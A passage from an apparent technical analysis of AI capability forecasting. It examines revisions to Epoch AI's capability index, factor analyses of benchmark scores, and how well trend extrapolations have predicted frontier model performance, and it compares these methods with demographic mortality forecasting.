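| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | 145.2–148.3 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | Fixed |

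The gap between o3 and GPT-5, released four months apart, shrank from 5.7 points to 2.9. Changes in how Epoch AI handles reasoning settings explain little of this. An intermediate version of the index that still listed settings by name already put o3 at 146.8. That version also used GPT-5's high setting as the anchor instead of medium, but the same switch in the early version would have raised o3 by only 0.3 points. Most of the revision must come from new scores, new benchmarks or other changes to the method.

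For Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3, the early value lies outside the later interval. Those intervals measure uncertainty within one version of the index, so a forecaster should expect larger revisions than the intervals imply.

The anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no intervals because they define the scale. Other models' intervals tend to widen with distance from the anchors. In September 2026 the interval was about 3 points wide for o3, 6 for Claude Fable 5 (index value 162.5), and 18 for LLaMA-7B (96.0). The newest models, where a forecast starts, therefore have less certain values than models between the anchors.

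Demographers also re-estimate the whole index when they add a year, but their age groups stay the same. Adding a benchmark is more like adding a new age group with data only for recent years. Anyone who backtests a capability forecast has to allow for this, because a forecast made on one version of the index is not directly comparable with values from a later version.

### What a point on the scale means

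Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability* objects that the size of these intervals depends on modeling assumptions, as it does with IQ points.

Ho and colleagues' tests partly support the objection, because a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the logistic curve. On a single benchmark, a rise from 85% to 95% means three times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60% under the logistic curve, but the same gain under the straight line. The choice probably matters less with many overlapping benchmarks, because most models then have some scores in the middle range, where the two curves are similar. Still, we can't tell from the scores alone whether two gains at different levels are equally large.

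To give the scale a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared capabilities with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete at a given success rate. Their formula, in minutes, is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The comparison was a useful outside check, but it would no longer be independent because the current ECI includes METR's time horizons among its benchmarks.

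### New, split and advertised benchmarks

Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these tests, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5 score 2% and 4% on a new benchmark. The equation then gives a difficulty of 4.7. The difficulty would be 6.7 if the better model had scored 3%, and 4.1 if it had scored 5%. An error of one percentage point can therefore raise the estimate by 2.0 or lower it by 0.7, so random errors push it up on average. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, so an overestimate of 2.0 would delay the predicted date of a 50% score by about three and a half years.

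The results also depend on how researchers divide up the tests. MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, enters the fit as one score per model. Splitting it into two equally difficult halves would make it count twice, although the answers would be the same. Fitting individual questions instead of benchmark scores would avoid this. The current ECI has four entries for FrontierMath, an old and a new version of each of two difficulty levels, but if a model has scores on both versions of a level, only the new one is used. Lee–Carter has the same weakness, since splitting an age group in two would give those ages more weight in the decomposition.

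Developers may also train their models to do well on the benchmarks whose results they advertise. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a result and from benchmarks on which none had. Estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, which is less than three months of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, so the result is inconclusive.

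### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for. It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. For all scores together it was 0.86, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The combined figure is higher partly because it includes differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which the model also accounts for.

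The 0.71 is more comparable to the 93% that Girosi and King found for one component of US men's mortality, because both measure variation around each row's own average. The comparison is loose, since one figure is for scores and the other for log death rates, but it suggests that a single number describes benchmark scores less completely than it describes death rates in a country like the United States.

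Models with nearly the same index value can therefore have quite different scores on the same benchmark. In the early version of the ECI, o3 and GPT-5 mini had values of 144.3 and 144.1 at their high settings, but o3 solved 10% of the FrontierMath problems and GPT-5 mini solved 20%. Some prediction errors are also similar across models from the same developer. Several Claude models, for example, scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images.

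## How many factors benchmark scores contain

A second or third number per model might capture patterns that a single capability index misses, such as the strengths and weaknesses that models from one developer share. Researchers' estimates of how many numbers are needed range from one to eight.

Many studies of benchmark scores use factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis. Principal components account for all the variation in a table of scores, including noise that affects only one benchmark. Factor analysis accounts only for the variation that benchmarks share, called the common variance. A factor is an unobserved ability that would produce this shared variation. Because common variance is smaller than total variance, a factor that accounts for 60% of the total variance might account for 75% of the common variance.

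Any noisy table yields many components, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps each component that accounts for more variation than one average benchmark. Parallel analysis, which is usually stricter, keeps a component only if it accounts for more variation than the matching component in random tables of the same size.

The first study of this kind on language models found three related factors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). In that 2023 study, Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models on tasks from HELM, a broad collection of tests, and named the factors comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest factor, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 tests. They found one general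 factor that accounted for 66% of the variation and a smaller one that mixed reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues used several principal components of a table of benchmark scores with few gaps to predict results on other tasks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes the second of those components as weighted toward mathematics and coding, and the third as mainly programming.

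### A stable first factor and a changing second

Later studies of stronger models also found one dominant factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard whose operator runs every test itself under the same conditions. On July 6, 2026, it had results on all 12 chosen benchmarks for 96 model configurations (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting). The first component accounted for 79% of the variation, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and ten benchmarks from the same leaderboard and also found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

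In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. The main result therefore comes from the 19 models with scores on all five of the best-covered benchmarks. For these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores and the second for 7%.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham analyzed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found a much lower figure for the first component, about half. The second component was barely larger than one would expect from random data, according to parallel analysis. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values on it were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

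Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled the largest set of benchmarks, a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with scores in 23% of the cells. They hid some of the scores and predicted them using different numbers of components, and two components gave the smallest error. They also examined blocks of the table with no missing scores. In a block of 42 models and four benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variation and two for 98%. In a block of 11 models and seven benchmarks, the figures were 78% and 91%.

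The first component looks alike in the last three studies, since the benchmarks all have weights of the same sign. The second component differs:

| Analysis | One end of the second component | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Grade-school arithmetic problems, short programs | Competition mathematics, graduate-level science |
| Burnham | Multi-step tasks with software tools | Vision, research mathematics |
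| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Long documents, coding | Web search by agents, competition mathematics |

If the second component were a basic property of language models, it should look more alike from one table to the next.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It draws repeated samples of questions from the leaderboard's six benchmarks and compares six possible structures. In the table below, misfit measures how far the correlations implied by a structure are from the real ones, so lower is better. The last column is the chance that the structure gives a higher probability to a correct answer it has not seen than to a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50.

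| Structure | Misfit | Accuracy on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

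The structure with a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors did best overall, since it also had the smallest average error on held-out answers. Unrelated factors alone predicted almost as well, because a model's answers to other questions on the same benchmark are usually enough to predict its answer to a new one. But that structure had the largest misfit, because it implies that benchmarks are uncorrelated. The most flexible structure had the smallest misfit but predicted much worse, which suggests that it was fitting noise.

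### A shared trend creates correlation

Models released years apart differ in nearly every way, so scores on any two benchmarks on which models have improved will be correlated. In this invented example, one model comes out each year and takes two tests.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, score | 24 | 33 | 46 | 63 | 84 |
| Test B, score | 7 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 53 |
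| Test A, minus trend | +4 | −2 | −4 | −2 | +4 |
| Test B, minus trend | −3 | +6 | 0 | −6 | +3 |

The scores have a correlation of 0.95. For two standardized series with correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, which is 97% here. The trend lines rise by 15 points a year on test A and 10 on test B. Subtracting them reduces the correlation to exactly zero and the first component's share to 50%, the lowest possible with two series. Knowing that a model did unusually well on test A for its year therefore does not help predict whether it also did unusually well on test B.

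Real scores keep much of their correlation after this adjustment. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment in a three-factor version, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to +33 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. With one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting, the drop was 24 points.

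The remaining correlation means that models that score well for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on others. Model size probably explains part of this, because companies release large and small models in the same month. When Kearns adjusted for size instead of date, using older open models, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Zhu points out that subtracting the trend also removes real progress. If a single ability had improved steadily and raised every score, subtracting the trend would remove most of the evidence for it. The test is useful for comparing models released at about the same time, but forecasters can't use it to learn why all the scores have been rising together.

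Burnham describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Past scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, a forecast for all benchmarks depends on developers continuing to spend on each of them, and scores in a neglected subject could fall behind the general trend.

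### Why the counts differ

The first component's share depends on which models are included, because a wide range of ability makes the common part of the variation large relative to the rest. Krakauer calculated the share separately for four periods, using four benchmarks. It was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then 80% for seven models, then 64% for four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer attributes the fall to the arrival of specialized reasoning models. But four models are very few, as the paper acknowledges, and by then leading models scored close to the top of some of these tests, where small differences are mostly noise. When Krakauer added the new models to all the earlier ones, the share stayed above 90%.

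Large samples have a different problem. Many of the 4,000 entries Hardy and colleagues used are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so they provide much less independent information than 4,000 unrelated models would.

A factor can appear only if several benchmarks measure it. Zhu dropped the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it, which ruled out a vision factor like the one in Burnham's contrast. However, benchmarks in the same category do not correlate much more strongly than benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. It cautions that benchmarks with few scores spread over many years will show higher correlations.

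The scale of the scores can create a factor where none exists. Suppose one ability determines everything, and five models have capabilities of −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6. With slopes of 1, the logistic equation behind the ECI gives these scores:

| Capability | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test (difficulty 0) | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Hard test (difficulty 4) | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

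The easy test separates the weak models and the hard test separates the strong ones, so their raw scores correlate at only 0.74, even though their logits correlate at 1. Principal component analysis of the raw scores would therefore find a second component that contrasts easy tests with hard ones. Krakauer used raw scores, and the second component in that analysis contrasts the two easier problem sets with the two harder ones. It may partly reflect this effect instead of the split between execution and reasoning that Krakauer proposes. In Zhu's data, switching from raw scores to logits raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 91.8%.

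Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the remaining variation was negatively correlated for seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.24. Most of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic of removing the component, although Krakauer treats it as evidence of trade-offs hidden by general ability. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, each model's remaining scores must sum to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The two strongly positive correlations that remained are more informative. They were between competition mathematics and graduate science, and between arithmetic problems and short programs.

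Researchers must also decide how to handle missing scores. Burnham kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models, so the result depends partly on these estimates. Zhu used only complete rows, which left 96 of 421 configurations. Blocks with no missing scores also tend to be small. Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined one with 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can produce at most five components, however many abilities they have.

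An extension of the ECI to four skills had too few scores to identify those skills from the data alone. The researchers included human test-takers because most people do well on abstract puzzles and badly on graduate science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, and a single index can't reproduce both orderings. Only 6% of the cells in the score table were filled, and repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of skills. The researchers then assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. With these assumptions, the runs agreed on four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. A forecaster should be careful with such an index, because the second assumption builds part of the upward trend into it.

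The number of factors found also depends on the stopping rule. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. They used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the total variation explained, and parallel analysis might have led them to keep fewer factors.

### Mathematics and software

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering show the smaller differences without anyone having to settle the number of factors. In September 2026, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest general ECI, at 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a general ECI of 164 but led on software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. A forecaster using only the general index would have expected Astra to lead by two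 points on software engineering, but it trailed by three.

These gaps are small. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier rises by about 13 ECI points a year, and at that pace a three-point lead equals less than three months of progress. The general values of models at this level have intervals about six points wide. A subject index can rest on less evidence, because Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in the subject with scores between 5% and 95%.

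The pattern is more convincing because it has lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general index implied. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general values. The ranking of individual models also goes out of date quickly. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer versions of both models were at the top of the general index by November.

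### Comparing the shares with mortality

In Clark's mortality data, the first component accounted for 91.8% of the total variation. Zhu's figure for logits is also 91.8%, but it is a share of the common variance divided among three factors, so the match is a coincidence.

Clark also applied principal component analysis to the 84 summary numbers from an earlier decomposition, which had already removed some of the noise in individual death rates. Benchmark researchers usually start from the scores themselves.

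The number of rows matters as well. If every pair of benchmarks has correlation r, the first component of K standardized benchmarks accounts for

r + (1 − r)/K

of the variation. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 76% for five benchmarks but 71% for fifty. Krakauer's 90%, from five benchmarks, would probably be lower in a table as broad as the one that Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled.

The figures in both fields include a long common trend. Some of Clark's countries have records going back to the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and mortality has since fallen greatly at almost every age. A fair comparison would use logits and complete tables of similar size for both fields, and would remove the trend from each.

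### Filling in scores and forecasting new models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used their two components to build BenchPress, a program that estimates the scores a model would get on tests nobody has run. It converts scores to logits, standardizes each benchmark, and predicts the result for model m on benchmark b as

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁(m)v₁(b) + u₂(m)v₂(b)

A model's or benchmark's offset is the difference between its average and the overall average. The u terms describe the model, and the v terms are the benchmark's loadings. Each model has three numbers, the two u terms and an offset that works as a rough capability index. When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, the median error on the hidden scores was 4.6 percentage points.

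In a test closer to forecasting, the researchers took each of 27 models, fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, and then revealed a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the prediction error because the researchers counted each revealed score as an error of zero. If a model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is only the third-smallest of the 15 errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

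Even this test starts after the model exists and someone has run at least one benchmark on it. A forecaster predicting the scores of a model due in two years has no results for it and must predict its capability from the trend. Zhu's study gives an idea of how much accuracy this loses. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of tools. A model's average on the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%, although this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Release timing and scale alone accounted for only 46%. That test was also easier than a real forecast, because the fitting data included models released both before and after the ones being predicted.

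An error in forecasting capability can cause a much larger error in a predicted score than is typical when filling in a missing score. If a forecaster predicts an ECI of 145 for a model that turns out to have 150, the predicted score on the ARC-AGI puzzles will be 24 percentage points too low, even if the benchmark's curve is exactly right.

The loadings may also change. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their models from the oldest third and then from the middle third, with three scores revealed in each case. Predictions from the middle third were significantly better, so relationships between benchmarks learned from older models seem to become less useful for predicting newer ones.

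A second component helps a forecaster only if its future path is predictable. The second component that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found does not rank models by strength. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has a higher value on it than GPT-5.5, from 2026. Burnham's second component mainly separates one company's models from another's, so the next frontier model's value on it will depend on which company releases the model and what that company trained it for.

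## How well forecasts from a capability trend have done

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) used a capability trend to forecast benchmark scores for the start of 2026.

They worked in two steps. First they drew a straight line through the capability of frontier models against release date. Then they fitted a logistic curve that converts capability into a score on one benchmark:

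capability = c × date + d

score = σ(e × capability + f)

Putting the first equation into the second and taking logits gives

logit score = (e × c) × date + constant

So the logit of every benchmark's score rises linearly over time, at a rate that depends on the benchmark. This is the Lee–Carter forecast in different notation, with c as the drift and e as the loading.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of capability: the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they only describe a model relative to the others in the pool.

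To backtest the method, they took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks and divided them into four roughly equal groups by release date. They fitted the equations to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points, calculated as a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight.

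| Capability measure | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None, straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date and the first component did best in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues nevertheless used Elo for their real forecast, because almost every frontier model had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark scores. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest gave little evidence about a forecast eleven months ahead.

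### The forecast for January 2026

The main target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have checked. A model's score on it depends heavily on the scaffold, the program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple scaffolds and the best ones.

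| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | No forecast |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human expert performance. The central forecast was that models would reach this score around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

For SWE-bench Verified, *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) cites a leaderboard score of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is 23 points above the forecast for simple scaffolds and 10 points below the forecast for the best scaffolds.

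The run cost $0.75 per problem, which suggests a fairly simple setup. If so, the first forecast was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected simple scaffolds to reach 90% in January 2028. A straight line in logits from 54% in January 2026 to 90% two years later reaches 76.8% around January 2027, more than a year after Opus 4.5 came out.

The second forecast is harder to judge because someone with a better scaffold may have scored above 76.8% by January. The forecast was therefore at most 10 points too high, which is close to the typical error in the backtest. It also rested on weaker data, because the scores came from different scaffolds and the curve mixed progress in models with progress in the programs around them.

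Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious. They had fitted nearly all of the forecasts to models whose gains came mainly from larger pretraining runs, and reasoning models had just begun to appear.

### Half a unit of capability a year

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their own capability index instead of Elo ratings. They estimated the trend among frontier models at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16). They projected a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

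They translated this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their published formula doesn't quite reproduce that figure. A capability of 4.4 gives about 115,000 minutes, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. A capability of 4.5 gives 17 weeks around the clock. Each extra 0.1 units of capability lengthens the time horizon by 45%, so rounding alone can make a difference this large. The same formula implies that time horizons double about every four months.

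Claude Opus 4.5, whose capability is almost equal to GPT-5's, provides one early check on the formula. The formula gives it a time horizon of 3 hours, which is below METR's estimate of 4.8 hours but well inside the estimate's interval of 1.8 to 20 hours. Epoch AI lists METR's estimate with its index data.

The trend has held up so far. Starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, a rise of 13.1 points a year gives a forecast of 161.0 for June 9, 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was released. That model's score is now 162.5, so the forecast was 1.5 points too low, or about six weeks of progress. This check is approximate because Ho and colleagues estimated their trend on an older version of the index.

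A forecast with an earlier start date would have been less accurate. When Ho and colleagues fitted their line only to models available at the start of September 2024, it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They chose that date as the least favorable one, just before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

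### The slope changed in 2024

To see whether progress had sped up, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines joined at a bend and found the date for the bend that best fit the data. That date was April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, 1.95 times the earlier rate.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It dated the bend to April 8, 2024. The table gives its estimates, with 90% intervals computed by repeatedly resampling the data.

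| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the bend (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the bend (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The two results are not independent, because Ho and colleagues used much of the same data. The evidence for some increase is fairly strong, since the whole interval for the ratio is above 1. The date of the increase is much less certain. The bent line fitted the redrawn data better than a single straight line 90% of the time by one standard criterion and about 80% by a stricter one.

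April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models came out. The method may explain the gap, because it requires the two lines to meet and so cannot show a sudden jump. In a later analysis, using index values from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning frontier models, which rise by about 14 and 6 points a year, respectively. When o1-mini came out on September 12, 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. Extended backward, the two lines cross in early February 2024, so a jump in September can look like a bend several months earlier.

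### Eight curves on four measures

A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better test is whether it predicts data that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran such a test in April with eight curves, each a function of time with parameters to estimate.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
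| Bent line | One line, or two that meet |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The last curve reaches infinity at a finite date, t₀. Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning problems.

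The test used an expanding window. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted all later observations. They then added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted the rest, repeating this to the end of the record. The starting points for the other measures ranged from January 2024 to January 2025, chosen so that each curve had at least four or five observations. The researchers recorded errors for the next observation and for forecasts 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, with six months ahead as the main test.

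They also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, so that a period with many releases would not count for more than one with few. They then checked whether the top-ranked curve stayed first when they left out single observations or blocks of days.

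The reasoning split did best across the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. On these measures, reasoning models started from a higher level than earlier models and then improved two to three times as fast. On any single measure, though, several of the accelerating curves did about as well. A quadratic and a hyperbola can be nearly identical over six months but far apart over five years, so the test provides little evidence about the long-run path.

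The winning curve also relied on hindsight. In June 2024 a forecaster had no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and no grounds for sorting models into these two groups. The test supports using the split to describe what happened and to make forecasts after the change, but it doesn't show that anyone could have used the split to predict the change.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such work. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

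If the difference is real, WeirdML's loading has fallen, meaning its scores now rise more slowly relative to general capability than they used to. Lee–Carter forecasts failed in a similar way when improvement moved from young ages to old ones. The three measures that sped up rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the results. Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

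### The Lee–Carter drift rule applied to the ECI

A demographer would forecast the ECI by dividing its total change by the time elapsed and extending that rate from the last value. The calculations below use Epoch AI's index values from September 1, 2026.

Suppose a forecaster had done this in June 2024. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, 1.27 years later. The drift is 3.8/1.27, or 3.0 points a year. Extending it by 1.97 years, to June 9, 2026, gives

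130.0 + 1.97 × 3.0 = 135.9

Claude Fable 5, released that day, has a value of 162.5. The forecast was 26.6 points too low and captured less than a fifth of the rise. At 3 points a year, the frontier would have reached 162.5 in 2035.

The actual value for June 2026 was also above the usual 95% forecast interval. Five models held the record between March 2023 and June 2024, which gives four steps. The interval allows for the small number of steps, their unequal lengths and uncertainty about the drift. It runs from about 114 to 158, which covers almost any outcome a forecaster might have thought plausible.

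Part of the error comes from using only two observations. GPT-4 was 3.2 points above Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models when it came out, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.1 points below it. Under the drift rule, this 4.3-point difference counts as slow progress and lowers the slope by 3.4 points a year. Extending the line's slope of 6.4 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given 142.6, still about 20 points too low. The line includes models from after June 2024, so a forecaster could not have known that slope at the time.

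The first model in the record matters even more. Epoch AI's longer series, from December 2025, includes older models, although their values are very uncertain. The next table applies the drift rule to that series, always ending with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

| First model | Value | Drift (points a year) | Forecast for June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 104.0 | 10.3 | 150.2 |
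| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 5.0 | 139.9 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.3 | 136.5 |

Moving the start of the record by 15 months changes a two-year forecast by almost 14 points, about a year of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI's bent line rises 8.3 points a year before April 2024, while the record starting with GPT-4 suggests only 3, because the bent line starts earlier and includes the rapid gains before GPT-4.

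Shorter records usually gave better forecasts in the mortality tests by Booth and colleagues, but here the shortest record gives the worst forecast, because the frontier hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4. In the September 2026 values, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points in February 2024.

### Forecasts after reasoning models arrived

The drift rule did better once some reasoning models were in the record. The next table gives forecasts for June 9, 2026, each made after a new frontier model came out. The actual value on that date was 162.5. In one column the record starts with GPT-4, and in the other it starts with o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024.

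| Last model in the record | Record starts with GPT-4 | Record starts with o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 135.9 | |
| o1, December 2024 | 156.5 | 176.5 |
| o3, April 2025 | 158.5 | 167.3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 158.3 | 162.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 160.3 | 162.4 |

Forecasts from the long record are always too low because its average includes the slow period. The first forecast from the short record is 14 points too high. At that point the record covers only the three months from o1-mini to o1, and the forecast extends it by almost 18 months, which magnifies any unusual step between the two models. By August 2025 the short record covers 11 months, and its forecast is right to within 0.1 points.

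Such accuracy is partly luck, since the values of frontier models at this level have intervals several points wide. The forecaster would also have had to know that o1-mini was the right starting point and to have the 2026 values. The version of the index matters because any change in o3's value changes the April 2025 forecast by nearly three times as much. In Epoch AI's December 2025 series, o3 was 0.3 points lower, which by itself would have lowered that forecast from 167.3 to 166.4.

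### The latest models against the trend

From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the index rose by 25.8 points in 1.74 years, a drift of 14.9 points a year. Extending that drift from Fable 5 gives 168.8 for November 12, 2026. Epoch AI's regression line for reasoning models gives 168.0 for the same day, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

To construct that interval, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 redrawn versions of the index and added the scatter of individual models around each line. The interval covers uncertainty about both the scores and the slope, but it assumes that the line stays straight. It also applies to the next model to set a record. Between records, the best model on the market falls behind the rising line. On September 1, 2026, for example, Fable 5 still led but was 2.7 points below the line.

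The next record came in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, as Lee reported. Epoch AI's line was between 165 and 166 that month, and the drift rule gives 166 to 167, so both were within about a point. Neither forecast used Astra's score, so this is a true test, although it looks only a few months ahead.

Later updates have changed the scores against which the forecast is checked. Lee reported a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. Astra's score had therefore probably risen too. Fable 5's score had been revised in a similar way. When it took the lead in June, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. By September 1 the two were at 162.5 and 161.7.

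These changes directly affect forecasts. If Fable 5 had stayed at 161, the drift rule would have given 167.0 for mid-November instead of 168.8.

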